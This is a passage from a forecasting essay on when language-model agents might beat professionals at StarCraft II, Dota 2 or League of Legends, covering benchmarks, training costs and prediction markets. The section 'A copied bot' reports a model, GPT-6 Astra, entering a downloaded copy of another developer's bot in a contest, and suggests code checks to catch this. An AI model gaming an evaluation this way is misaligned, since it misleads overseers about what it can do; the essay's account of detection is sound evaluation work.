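The bots also act far faster than a person can, because they send separate commands to every soldier and worker. Under AlphaStar's limit of 264 actions a minute, the bot that Song faced would have lost about 98.6% of its actions. The forum contributor doubted that bots would be very strong without superhuman speed. The report's standard for expert level limits speed, so the best human-written bots may be weaker than C rank under that standard.

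A bot written by a language model could beat Stardust fairly soon. That would be real progress in programming, but the gap in skill between Stardust and a top professional is probably much larger than the gap between Astra's bots and Stardust.

### A copied bot

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra downloaded Stardust and entered the copy in the live StarSkirmish contest, which runs alongside the benchmark, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026). McPheeters removed the copied code and let Astra continue. IT之家's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026) reports that the cleaned bot could beat top bots within hours, but Slashdot quotes posts in which McPheeters suggests that Astra had 0 wins and 1,000 losses by that Sunday.

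Before counting a win, a judge should compare the program's code with that of every strong public bot. Some overlap isn't evidence of copying, because Stardust uses the same two libraries that StarSkirmish gives to every model. The judge therefore needs to look mainly at the code that chooses strategies and controls soldiers. The judge should also build the program from the submitted code, to ensure that the version that plays is the one that passed the check.

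The second version of the benchmark cut off internet access, which helps. But Stardust's code is public, so a model may have seen it in training and be able to reproduce parts of it from memory. The comparison is therefore necessary even when the logs show no downloads.

People also copy bots. Stardust's licence forbids entering a modified version in a contest without Nielsen's written consent. Nielsen added this condition because many barely changed copies of an earlier bot, Locutus, had been entered in tournaments in 2018.

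### Weeks instead of an hour

McPheeters plans versions of StarSkirmish with substantially longer runs, since the best models now benefit from working for more than an hour. It isn't known how much the extra time would help, but forecasters can look at how much a model's rating rises each time the run length doubles. Three weeks is 504 hours, or about nine doublings of one hour. If each doubling added 50 rating points, a three-week run would add 450, just enough to match the three strongest bots. If each added 20, the model would still be 270 points behind and would win about 17% of its games against them.

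Both figures are invented, but runs of one, two, four and eight hours would be enough for a first estimate. The gains might also shrink as the easy improvements run out.

In StarSkirmish, the harness condenses the model's working record whenever it reaches about 250,000 tokens. Over a three-week run, this could happen hundreds of times, and each time the model might lose the reason for an earlier decision. Gemini's decline in LLM Skirmish suggests that keeping the full record can also hurt performance. The model would need to keep good notes and rerun old tests after every change.

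More time may not be enough if the program still consists of written rules. People have been improving such programs for many years, and in 2021 the best programs perhaps ranked in the middle of the human ladder. A language model can write rules faster than a hobbyist and might find better ones, but to reach expert level it would need to write a much stronger program than any human developer has.

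### Training a network instead of writing rules

The language model could instead train a neural network to play the game. AlphaStar, a neural network trained to play StarCraft II, reached Grandmaster, so this method can produce far better players than Stardust seems to be. The language model would do the work that DeepMind's researchers did for AlphaStar.

1. It would write software that turns each game state into numbers for the network and turns the network's output into orders.
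2. It would collect recorded human games and train the network to imitate them.
3. It would run a league like AlphaStar's.
4. It would watch for signs that training had gone wrong, such as strategies that keep returning in a cycle, and change the training when they appeared.
5. It would test the network against outside bots and people.

This is easier now than it was for DeepMind because the methods are published, so an agent wouldn't have to invent the league or discover that imitation helps. The fourth step may be the hardest. When OpenAI Five's heroes kept avoiding Roshan, someone had to notice the missing behaviour, guess the cause and change the game to fix it. An agent that checked only whether the win rate was rising could miss such a problem for weeks.

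Evidence from a simpler game, Planet Wars, is mixed. Players send fleets to capture planets, and researchers enter programs in regular contests. In June 2026, Lucas wrote in *Planet Wars AI @ IEEE WCCI 2026* that human ingenuity and reinforcement learning had achieved the best results so far, and that systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the best versions had done very well in many other fields but not yet in this one. However, a program designed by one such system came third in a September 2025 contest. The winner of a 2026 contest combined hand-written rules with a simulator that predicted the consequences of each proposed action.

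These results suggest that training a network works better than having a language model write rules. But people designed the training, so the results don't show whether a language model could run it. Lucas was also describing only a few contest entries, and a well-funded laboratory might do much better.

Programs that learn did not always win earlier StarCraft contests. MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a Starcraft shootout* describes an AIIDE contest in which older techniques won. Self-play needs a lot of computing power, which the next section estimates, so good rules can be the better choice when the budget is small.

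Neither StarSkirmish nor LLM Skirmish tests whether an agent can manage weeks of self-play training without human help, or whether the resulting player could compete with prepared professionals under a human speed limit. An intermediate test would give an agent a month, a fixed computing budget and one Brood War map, then pit the trained network against bots it had not played in training. Beating Stardust under those conditions, at no more than 264 actions a minute, would be much better evidence about this approach than a higher score in the one-hour benchmark.

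## How much computing power it takes and who has it

Self-play takes millions of practice games. A company could now train a StarCraft specialist for about a million dollars, while training a large language model on as many games as AlphaStar played could cost hundreds of millions. Playing a match with a trained model costs far less than training either one.

### What OpenAI Five used

Researchers often measure the computation in a training run in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations, the work a computer does in a day at 10^15 operations a second. Berner and colleagues estimate that OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days when it beat OG, and 820 when OpenAI switched it off nine days later. OpenAI gave a round figure of 800 in its April 2019 announcement.

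These figures cover only optimisation, which means adjusting the neural network. OpenAI also needed a second group of chips to choose the moves in the practice games, and ordinary processors to run the games. Each of these three jobs accounted for about 30% of the cost, and overheads made up the other 10%.

| | OpenAI Five | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
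| Chips adjusting the network | 480–1,536 | 512 |
| Chips choosing moves | 500–1,440 | 512 |
| Processor cores running games | 80,000–172,800 | 51,200 |
| Days of training | 180, spread over almost ten months | 55 |

The figure of 180 days agrees with OpenAI's announcement, which reported 45,000 years of practice at an average of 250 years a day. Berner and colleagues give the end date of the retraining run as 12 June 2019 in one place and 12 July in another. The July date must be right, because the run began on 18 May, took two months and included a planned change on day 42, which was 29 June.

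The retraining run also shows how much a good design matters. OpenAI said it had trained the system that beat OG, the world champions, with eight times as much computing as the version that lost in August 2018, so the losing version used about 100 petaflop/s-days. With the finished design, 150 petaflop/s-days were enough to train a system that defeated the one that beat OG.

### From petaflop/s-days to dollars

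The cost of the main run's optimisation on today's chips takes three steps to work out:

1. 770 × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 6.7 × 10^22 operations.
2. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the advertised maximum for Nvidia's H100, a common rental chip. The work then takes 1.7 × 10^8 seconds, or about 46,000 hours.
3. At $3 an hour, 46,000 hours cost about $140,000.

The $3 rental price is an assumption, since prices depend on the supplier and the length of the contract. The assumed chip speed is a bigger source of error. In the retraining run, each of the 512 optimisation chips managed only about 5.3 × 10^12 useful operations a second, and step 2 assumes that a current chip would do 75 times as much. That may be too high, because small networks often leave a large chip partly idle. If the chip reached only a tenth of the assumed speed, the cost would be $1.4 million.

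Either way, running the games would cost more:

80,000 cores × 180 days × 24 hours ≈ 346 million core-hours

172,800 cores × 180 days × 24 hours ≈ 746 million core-hours

At an assumed 2 cents per core-hour, that costs $7 million to $15 million, roughly 50 to 110 times the $140,000 for optimisation. In 2019, running the practice games and optimisation cost about the same. Operations on AI chips have since become much cheaper, but the game's own code still has to run on an ordinary processor for each practice game. Newer processors are faster, which might halve the cost of running the games.

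A team can't save much computing power by training on the same game data several times. When Berner and colleagues used each piece of data two or three times, learning could take twice as long. Using it eight times might have prevented the system from becoming competent at all.

By the same method, the retraining run would cost about $1.4 million today. Nearly all of that would pay for its 68 million core-hours, and optimisation would cost $27,000. So a team that had OpenAI's finished design might pay $1.4 million for a system as good as OpenAI Five, while a team that had to develop the design as it went might pay five to ten times as much.

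### What AlphaStar used

DeepMind trained AlphaStar on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Vinyals and colleagues report that DeepMind trained 12 agents for 44 days, using 32 TPUs for each agent, or 384 in total. Each TPU has eight cores, and each agent used 128 cores to choose moves and another 128 to learn.

The Register (2019) gives the rental price at the time as $8 an hour per unit:

384 units × 44 days × 24 hours × $8 ≈ $3.2 million

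DeepMind presumably paid less, because Google owns it. The games ran on about 50,400 processor cores and used 53 million core-hours, which adds $1.1 million to the cost at 2 cents per core-hour.

Vinyals and colleagues describe the chips they used but not the number of operations, so the conversion for OpenAI Five doesn't work here. If we cautiously assume that one current chip does only as much as one of these older units, then at $3 an hour the chips would cost $1.2 million and the whole run $2.3 million, though the real figure is probably lower.

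DeepMind trained the version that beat TLO and MaNa on 16 TPUs per agent for 14 days, about a sixth of the final version's chip time per agent. But the earlier version played only one race on one map.

### What smaller budgets bought

Several groups have since tried to do the same with less computing power. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that Tencent trained for 57 days on 144 Nvidia V100 chips and 13,440 processor cores. At the same assumed prices, the chips would cost $590,000 and the processors $370,000, just under $1 million in total. This estimate is also cautious, because current chips are much faster than the V100. The system played 25.7 million training games, so each would cost less than 4 cents.

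Han and colleagues first tried a small version of AlphaStar's league, which learned at about a thirtieth of the original's speed. It failed repeatedly. Within days, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks and stopped exploring other strategies. The team then added six hand-written rules, such as which buildings to construct after seeing enemy aircraft, and trained opponents that specialised in particular strategies.

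The improved system won 11 of 12 games against two Grandmasters. The Grandmaster who beat it said it was bad at multitasking. The system played only Zerg on a single map, and it could see all the visible units without moving a camera.

Tencent's reduction in computing power was smaller than the difference in learning speed suggests. AlphaStar used about 17.7 million processor core-hours for each of the three races it learned, while TStarBot-X used 18.4 million for one. The cores may not be equivalent, but Tencent seems to have mostly reduced its use of AI chips, with hardly any reduction in the computing used to run the game.

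SCC, a system from the Beijing company inspir.ai, has the best documented results against professionals. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *SCC*, report that each agent learned from about 800 decisions a second, compared with 50,000 for AlphaStar. Over the whole run, that comes to

800 × 86,400 seconds × 58 days ≈ 4.0 × 10^9 decisions

AlphaStar's agents each processed about 1.9 × 10^11, or 47 times as many.

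Part of the saving came from a simpler network. Halving the width and height of the network's overview map cut the data for each decision by about half, with almost no loss of skill. Wang and colleagues also changed how they trained exploiters, the agents that search for weaknesses. DeepMind's exploiters started from an agent that had only imitated humans, while SCC's could start from the current best agent and earn rewards for following a chosen strategy, so they became effective much sooner.

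In June 2020, SCC beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, both 2–0. An evenly matched system would win all four games about 6% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that SCC was at least their equal under the conditions of the match. But the conditions favoured SCC, because both sides played Terran on the one map it had practised on, and it didn't use a camera. Its average speed had also risen to around 400 actions per minute during training, compared with AlphaStar's limit of 264, although the two figures count actions differently.

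The evidence for the other two systems is weaker. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, announced that its system DI-star had reached parity with top professionals. The claim that this took only five weeks of training comes from Zhou Hang, an eight-time Chinese StarCraft II champion who works for the company. But SenseTime has published the code, so others can test it. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang 2023) reports a "superhuman" system, ROA-Star, that used orders of magnitude less computing than AlphaStar. That comparison covers only one agent in the league and only games between two Protoss players, so the total computing would be higher.

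| System | Computing | Best result against humans |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, final version | 384 TPU units and 50,400 cores for 44 days | Grandmaster with all three races |
| TStarBot-X | 144 GPUs and 13,440 cores for 57 days | 11–1 against two Grandmasters |
| SCC | About 1,000 games at once per agent for 58 days | 4–0 against two professionals |
| DI-star | Five weeks of training | Parity with professionals, according to SenseTime |
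| ROA-Star | Orders of magnitude less than AlphaStar, according to Huang | Superhuman, according to Huang |

Roughly $1 million is enough to train a very strong player of one race on one map. Nobody has shown that it is enough to reach expert level in the full game under human limits on speed and vision.

### Training a general model on the game

All of these networks are much smaller than language models. AlphaStar has 139 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and SCC's final model has 49 million. A language model has billions, and each decision takes more computation the more parameters the model uses.

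As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two operations per parameter for each token it processes, and training on that token takes six more. Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters processes 1,000 tokens per decision, including its view of the game. Playing and learning then take

8 × 10^10 × 1,000 = 8 × 10^13 operations per decision

With SCC's 4.0 × 10^9 decisions, the total is 3.2 × 10^23 operations. This takes about 220,000 hours on the chip used in the earlier conversion and costs $670,000. The table gives the cost of training one agent at different scales.

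| Parameters | As many decisions as an SCC agent | As many as an AlphaStar agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | $0.7 million | $32 million |
| 100 billion | $7 million | $320 million |

A league of 12 agents on AlphaStar's scale would cost about $380 million with the smaller model and $3.8 billion with the larger one. These figures exclude the cost of the processors that run the games. They also rest on the optimistic assumption that chips work as efficiently when a model writes its replies as when it trains.

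A language model might need far less practice, however, because it starts with some information about the game. Han and colleagues found that their network took a long time to learn simple facts, such as which building it needed before it could train a certain soldier. A language model, like a person, can read this in the instructions. But it must still learn how to win battles, and nobody has measured how much practice it would save by starting with the rules.

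Learning from the screen would raise the cost again. Berner and colleagues gave OpenAI Five lists of numbers partly because drawing every frame of every practice game would have required many times more computing. To illustrate with an assumed figure, if drawing the screen made the games five times as expensive, the processor bill for the retraining run would rise from about $1.4 million to $6.8 million. This matters for Musk's challenge because Grok would have to play from a camera image.

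Developers could avoid much of this computation by training the general model on a few games and letting a smaller, faster model practise more. If the small model is also a general language model, the result could still meet a strict definition of game-specific training.

### Running a model fast enough to play

A trained specialist can play a match on very little hardware. AlphaStar ran on one consumer graphics card and took about 110 milliseconds to act on each observation. TStarBot-X ran on a laptop with a cheap graphics card, and running there added 134 milliseconds to the delay the agent chose for itself. AlphaGo needed much more hardware because it searched through possible moves during play. According to Han and colleagues, one version used 176 graphics chips and 1,202 processor cores.

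A large language model is slow mainly because a chip has to read all the parameters in use from memory for each new token. If a model uses 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, and the chip reads 3 × 10^12 bytes a second, each token takes about 33 milliseconds. A 50-token game command then takes about 1.7 seconds. Eight chips sharing the work could ideally cut this to 0.2 seconds, though passing data between them would add some delay.

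A League of Legends team of five copies of the model, each running on eight chips, would need 40 chips, which cost $120 an hour at the assumed price. A wealthy amateur could afford that for an evening. But this calculation covers only writing the order. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, its eight chips need another four seconds.

Access is a bigger problem than price. A customer who rents a closed model usually shares its chips with other customers and can't decide how the developer runs it. The developer can reserve chips for one match to shorten the model's response time, so it might field a much faster agent than outsiders can test with the same model. Independent tests may therefore understate how well the developer's agent could play. Anyone can do the same with an open model, whose parameters are public.

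### Who can do it in 2026

The table gives a rough judgement for each type of group, based on the costs above.

| Group | Train a specialist | Train a general model on the game | Run a general model fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | Yes | Yes, though the largest runs would be a major expense | Yes |
| Large game companies | Yes, and they control the game | Yes, with small open models | Yes, with open models |
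| Universities | One race and one map, with outside funding | Short runs with small open models | Small open models |
| Hobbyists renting models | Mostly imitation of human games | Light training of small open models | Small open models, or closed ones at the supplier's speed |
| Chinese laboratories | Yes | Yes, but it would take up scarce chips | Yes |

A hobbyist with $10,000 could spend half of it on 250,000 core-hours. Tencent's TStarBot-X used about 0.7 core-hours per game, so this would pay for roughly 350,000 games, or 1.4% of the number TStarBot-X played.

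Imitating human players takes much less computing power because it needs no new games. SCC's network won more than 70% of its games against the built-in Elite opponent after learning from only 4,638 recordings. But imitation alone leaves an agent far below professional level. TStarBot-X's imitation agent won 90% of its games against Elite but still lost some games to Platinum players.

Universities can reduce the computing power they need by making the problem smaller. Liu, Pang and colleagues, in *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, extract common sequences of actions from expert games and let the network choose among them. This cuts the number of possible actions about tenfold. But the network then can't easily do anything the experts never did, and this limitation matters more as its opponents get better.

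Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, so they would probably have to give up more of their other work to train a large model on StarCraft. The shortage matters much less for training specialists, since 144 older chips were enough for TStarBot-X. Chinese companies built that system, SCC, DI-star and the Honor of Kings system. A Chinese company could well be the first to build a hybrid agent, in which a language model directs a trained specialist.

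Grok's developer, xAI, already trains large language models, so a lack of chips is unlikely to be why Musk's challenge has not led to a match.

### Can small groups catch up?

The evidence from StarCraft II partly supports the view that falling costs will soon let small groups do what only DeepMind and OpenAI could do in 2019. About a year and a half after DeepMind's agent beat professionals, a company with 12 researchers did the same with far less training. Tencent and SenseTime have published their code, so the next group can build on it.

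The opposing view is that only large laboratories can reach expert level, because small projects save money by leaving out parts of the game. TStarBot-X and SCC, for example, each trained for one race on one map. SCC won at least 96% of games in tests on other maps and against other races, but its opponents were built-in programs. Humans would be better at finding what it hadn't learned.

The price of a successful run also excludes failed runs. Han and colleagues compared four versions of their method by training each one for a week on all their machines. If every version needed its own run, the comparison took 28 days, half as long as the main run. They chose when to switch on one of their improvements partly by judgement, because repeating the whole run with different settings was too expensive. A laboratory with ten times the budget could have tried several settings at once.

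Who can reach expert level depends on the method. Small groups have a real chance if they use a language model to write a bot. A language model that could manage the training by itself would need perhaps $1 million of computing for one race on one map, which many companies could afford. For several more years, only frontier laboratories are likely to train large general models through self-play, unless the models' existing knowledge greatly reduces the practice they need.

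Direct play requires no training on the game, so people outside AI laboratories can try it as soon as a capable model is available. They still depend on a laboratory to build that model, and probably to run it fast enough.

### What money does not buy

A larger budget speeds up training, but less than proportionally. Berner and colleagues found that learning from eight times as much data at once, which takes about eight times as many machines, made early training only about 2.5 times as fast. Reaching the same level would therefore cost roughly 3.2 times as much. They suspected that the speedup would be greater later in training, but a developer three months from a deadline still can't count on finishing in time just by renting more machines.

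Publishers control access to the games. Anyone can train an agent for StarCraft II, because it has a public interface and a large collection of recorded matches. But neither SCC nor TStarBot-X could play on the human ladder on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. Han and colleagues explain that this would have required Blizzard's permission. Both teams had to invite individual players instead, so their results come from few games.

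League of Legends is harder to train on because normal matches run on Riot's servers. An AI developer who wanted to run thousands of practice games at once would probably need Riot to supply a version that runs elsewhere. Riot could also refuse to allow an official match, however skilled the agent was.

Skilled people may cost more than chips. The OpenAI Five paper has 25 authors and the AlphaStar paper has 42, compared with 12 for SCC and 11 for TStarBot-X. Employing 12 people for 18 months at $200,000 a year each would cost $3.6 million, nearly four times the estimate for TStarBot-X's computing. The salary is invented, and not every author works full-time on a project. Cheaper chips won't reduce staff costs, though AI that writes and debugs the training software might.

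The biggest obstacle may be finding a reason to spend the money. OpenAI chose Dota 2 because it expected existing methods to fail and wanted to be forced to invent better ones, but it found that it mainly needed scale. Building another agent trained for a single game would teach a laboratory much less, and game companies have little use for one at full strength because most customers would lose to it every time.

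A general model that beat champions would be new and would bring its laboratory excellent publicity. If a laboratory already had a model that was good and fast enough, the match would be cheap. Fifty practice games and a best-of-seven series would take about 30 hours and cost $3,600 for the 40 chips. The $100,000 prize in the League of Legends criteria is far larger, but the laboratory would have to pay it only if its model lost.

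## Turning the evidence into dated probabilities

A forecaster can turn this evidence into a dated probability in five steps:

1. Fix the event, including the deadline and the conditions of the match.
2. Take a starting estimate from past cases.
3. Adjust it for how well agents play now.
4. Give each route its own estimate, because the evidence differs so much between them.
5. For each route, multiply the chance that someone makes a serious attempt by the chance that such an attempt succeeds. Then combine the routes.

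The example below uses the end of 2028, which is about 25 months away. Its inputs are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate.

### An example for the end of 2028

Suppose the event is that a language-model agent, or a program that a language model wrote or trained, wins a best-of-seven series against top professionals at StarCraft II, Dota 2 or League of Legends. The agent must play within speed limits but may read the positions of visible units from the game's data.

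Three of the five company projects compared earlier beat professionals, which gives a starting estimate of 60%. Adding SCC, which beat two professionals, and TStarBot-X, which played Grandmasters, gives four of seven, or 57%. Most of those wins came under easier conditions than this event allows, but the earlier teams had to invent their methods, while a new team could start from published code. The example assumes these differences cancel out and keeps 60% for game-specific training.

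The past cases are a weaker guide to the other routes. In bot writing, the language model would have to do the researchers' work itself, and bots written by the best model now win only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written bots. The example therefore lowers the chance to 40%, which is still generous. No past case resembles direct play, and today's agents play like beginners, so the example gives that route a 10% chance.

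| Route | Chance of a serious attempt | Chance that it succeeds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-specific training | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Bot writing | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Direct play | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Adding the last column gives 63%, but that counts a future twice if two routes succeed in it. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.70 × 0.76 × 0.91) ≈ 52%

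At the other extreme, game-specific training succeeds whenever any route does. The other two then add nothing, and the total is 30%.

The total is probably closer to 52% than to 30%, because the routes would have to be very closely linked to bring it down to 30%. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each route's chance of success is 1.5 times the original estimate if progress is fast and half the estimate if it is slow. The total is then 70% in the fast case and 29% in the slow one, an average of 49%. The link could be stronger if all three routes would fail for the same reason, such as professionals always finding a flaw in the agent during their practice games.

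The same numbers give rough estimates for other deadlines. If the monthly chance is constant and the total probability reaches 52% by the end of 2028, it is 31% by the end of 2027 and 76% by the end of 2030. The 2027 figure is surely too high, since AlphaStar took 25 months from its announcement to its first win over a professional. More of the probability therefore belongs near the end of the period.

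### What counts as a serious attempt

The columns for the chance of an attempt and the chance that an attempt succeeds must use the same definition of "attempt". If the definition includes hobbyists' weekend projects, the first chance is almost 100% but the second is tiny. Forecasters often include such projects when estimating the first number, then consider only efforts by labs like DeepMind when estimating the second.

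For game-specific training, a serious attempt might mean a full-time team with at least $1 million of computing power. An invented example earlier gave a 30% chance each year that a laboratory would start such a project. If the project needs at least a year, it has to start in the next 13 months, which has a 32% chance at that rate. The example's 50% therefore assumes either that there is more interest than that or that somebody has already started quietly. Using 32% instead lowers the total from 52% to 44%.

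### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. The ranges are also judgements, and they are wider where the evidence is thinner.

| Input | Range | Total if the routes are independent | Total if they are fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-specific training, attempt | 20–80% | 39–64% | 24–48% |
| Game-specific training, success | 30–80% | 41–59% | 24–40% |
| Bot writing, attempt | 30–90% | 44–59% | 30–36% |
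| Bot writing, success | 10–70% | 40–63% | 30–42% |
| Direct play, attempt | 70–100% | 51–52% | 30% |
| Direct play, success | 2–30% | 48–61% | 30% |

The most important input is whether anyone seriously trains a general model on one of these games. That depends mostly on what companies want to do, which no benchmark measures. The chance that bot writing succeeds matters nearly as much. How closely the routes are linked is almost as important as either, since it moves the total by 22 points.

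Assuming independent routes, the probability is 10% with every input at its low value and 91% with every input at its high value. So the method can't settle a disagreement between an optimist and a pessimist, but it shows them which inputs they disagree about.

### A stricter event

The League of Legends criteria set out earlier require an agent to play at human speed, seeing only the screen and with no training on the game. Only direct play can meet those conditions. In a forecast based on these criteria, the first input becomes the chance that a qualifying match takes place.

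Finding opponents shouldn't be hard. T1 accepted Musk's challenge, and Sheep Esports (2025) reported that the former professional Yiliang "Doublelift" Peng offered to shave his head if he lost to Grok. But a year of goodwill has not produced a match. A 40% chance of one by the end of 2028 seems reasonable. For the chance of winning it, the example halves the earlier 10%, because the agent must now also recognise objects on the screen and aim a pointer:

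0.4 × 0.05 = 2%

The estimated probability of the stricter event ranges from 1% to 3.5% as the chance of a match varies from 20% to 70%, and from 0.4% to 8% as the chance of winning varies from 1% to 20%. The estimate therefore depends more on ability than on anyone's willingness to try.

The two inputs also depend on each other, because companies choose when to play. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some company will have an agent good enough to win. If one does, there is a 60% chance that it stages a match. If none does, there is still a 5% chance that a company stages a losing match for publicity. The chance of a win is then 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%, and the chance of a match is 7.75%, so the agent has a 39% chance of winning if a match takes place. That is the correct forecast for a question that is cancelled if there is no match, even though the chance that a good enough agent exists is only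 5%.

### Extending a trend

A different method is to plot past scores against time and extend the line. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, did this for agents that fix software, solve cybersecurity puzzles and carry out AI research. Their method had two steps:

rating = c × release date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × rating + b))

The rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The first formula is a straight line fitted to the models that set a record when they came out. The second is an S-shaped curve, which keeps the predicted score between 0 and 100%.

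The method was checked on 38 models and six tests of knowledge and reasoning by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Some of these predictions were for only two months ahead, so they provide little evidence about forecasts several years out.

Their dated forecasts had wide ranges. For SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, they expected agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research, they had scores from only eight models. They expected agents to match the human experts around December 2026, with a range from August 2025 to May 2033.

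The harness also mattered a great deal. One Claude model fixed about 33% of the SWE-bench bugs in Pimpale and colleagues' simple harness and 62% in the best public one. Using only results from the simple harness delayed the forecast date for reaching 90% by almost two years, to January 2028.

Nobody has comparable data for real-time games. A trend line through the published StarCraft II and Brood War results would even slope downwards. The agent that Ma and colleagues built in 2023 played at Gold level, with scripts handling its fighting, while the agents in Swerdlow's later test played at beginner level.

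StarSkirmish may be the first test to provide a usable trend, but two results won't be enough. Suppose the test is repeated in April 2027 under the October 2026 conditions, and the best model wins 12% of its games against the three strongest bots, up from 7%. On an S-shaped curve, the same pace would bring the win rate to 50% in December 2028. But each result would rest on 270 games, so chance alone could produce much of the difference. The 95% range for the pace runs from roughly zero to twice the measured pace, so the win rate could reach 50% as early as November 2027, or never. The real range is wider, because games played by the same bot aren't independent.

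The two-step method also needs a general rating that predicts skill at the game, but general ability correlated at only 0.26 with StarSkirmish scores. The scale used for the forecast also has to include expert-level play. A curve fitted to results against bots would predict when a model will beat those bots, which are probably far weaker than a top professional.

### What the prediction markets imply

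No large prediction market has a question on when a language model will beat professionals at a real-time game under fair conditions. The closest questions are about chess, a card game and Musk's challenge.

The chess question is *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess*, on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. The opponent must have a classical rating of at least 2,700, and the two sides exchange moves in written notation. The model may run many copies of itself, but it may not use a chess engine, even one it wrote. There is no time limit. In October 2025, traders put the chance of a win by the model by the end of 2028 at 61%. That had fallen to 43% by February 2026 and was 48% in March.

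These movements are large for a question with almost three years to run, so small differences in price are weak evidence. Manifold has a second, much smaller market with the same title and mostly looser rules, which allow a part of the model to specialise in chess as long as that part also understands a human language. Its price should therefore have been higher, but it was 55% in October 2025, below the main market's.

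Chess doesn't require quick reactions, and a short line of text can describe the whole board. Direct play at StarCraft is harder in both respects, so giving it a probability as high as the chess market's requires a good reason. The chess market's probability isn't a strict upper limit, though, because a company might train a model on StarCraft and ignore chess, which would count as game-specific training.

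The chess market's price also reflects doubts about whether the match will happen. One trader thought that even if models became better than top grandmasters, they would probably never win such a game in public. Magnus Carlsen did play ChatGPT under roughly these conditions, but traders suspected that grandmasters accept such games only while they see no chance of losing. Companies, in contrast, prefer to play when they expect their models to win. If both sides wait for good odds, there may be no match when it would be most informative.

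Manifold's market on the card game, *LLM agent is able to reliably beat Slay the Spire 2*, stood at 42% in May 2026, with a deadline at the end of 2027. The agent only has to win three games in a row at the lowest difficulty, a lower standard than the title suggests. It may keep notes between games, but it can't use a program that evaluates its options.

That price soon looked too low. By August, agents had won 6 of 10 games at the lowest difficulty in the best example that Ajeya Cotra found. An agent that wins 60% of its games needs about nine games, on average, to win three in a row:

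1/0.6 + 1/0.6² + 1/0.6³ ≈ 9

With a 10% win rate it would need about 1,110, and the market's creator has threatened to add rules against such brute force. So the market could resolve "Yes" soon, but that would be weak evidence about real-time games, because Slay the Spire 2 is turn-based.

Traders in the market on Musk's challenge bet on whether Grok will beat T1 at League of Legends during 2026. The price was 11% in late April, according to Orrery's *Will Grok AI beat T1 in 2026?* (2026), a page that tracks the market, and 3% in August, according to Polymarket's *Will Grok AI beat T1 in 2026?* (2026). More than half of that fall could reflect the shorter time left, because if the chance of a Grok win were the same every month, 11% in late April would become about 6% by mid-August.

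Even 3% was probably too high. Someone who bet on "No" at 97 cents in August would earn about 3% by the end of the year, so traders had little incentive to push the price lower. A low price in a small market often means only that the event is unlikely, so a forecaster shouldn't read much into the difference between 1% and 3%.

Markets can also be too optimistic when prices are in the middle of the range. *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), another Astral Codex Ten column, describes an exciting claim whose price reached the 40s and 50s on Manifold and on two real-money markets, and attributes the overpricing to a shortage of well-informed bettors. Markets on whether a language model will beat a champion may have the same problem, because people enjoy betting on that kind of event.

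### General AI timelines

Some forecasts for AI as a whole are much bolder than these prices. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will speed up its own development and become better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work.

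If Patel is right about AI researchers, bot writing would benefit most, because an AI researcher could probably run a training project like AlphaStar's by itself. Direct play would benefit less, because a model could be an excellent researcher and still take seven seconds to react to an attack. Patel's 2030 forecast is about experts, but it isn't clear whether that includes people whose skill depends on split-second control.

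A forecaster can include a timeline like Erdil's by making separate estimates for the two cases. Suppose the broad event has an 80% chance if AI overtakes human experts before 2029, and a 35% chance otherwise:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 44%

Someone who gives the fast case 50% instead of 20% would get 58%. Each extra ten points on the fast case adds only 4.5 points, so even a large disagreement about general timelines changes the answer fairly little. The 80% isn't higher because someone still has to organise the match, and people might have more urgent things to do in that world. This calculation replaces the earlier one, because adding a bonus for fast progress to inputs that already assume some would count that progress twice.

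### The case for an early date

Specialised networks have already beaten professionals, so an agent would need to repeat and improve on published work rather than discover how to play. That would take perhaps $1 million of computing power for one race and one map. Language models can already write a working StarCraft bot in an hour, and they are getting cheap enough to make many attempts. According to McPheeters, GPT-6.1 Sol came second in the second version of StarSkirmish at just over a tenth of Astra's cost per run.

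Outsiders might get very little warning. Korzekwa recounts that on 3 November 2018, someone asked Vinyals whether people could play AlphaStar that day, and he replied that it was "still a bit early in the research". Within seven weeks, AlphaStar had beaten both TLO and MaNa 5–0.

A sceptic would answer that there were signs then, and those signs are missing now. By that November, AlphaStar could beat the hardest built-in opponent, and a well-funded team had worked on it for two years. Nobody has announced a similar project for a language model. Even repeating DeepMind's work would produce only a Grandmaster-level agent, which would not meet the event's requirements.

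This answer is a strong argument against direct play but a weaker one against the other routes, because a company could be training a model in private, as DeepMind did, and writing a bot might not need a large team.

### The case for a late date

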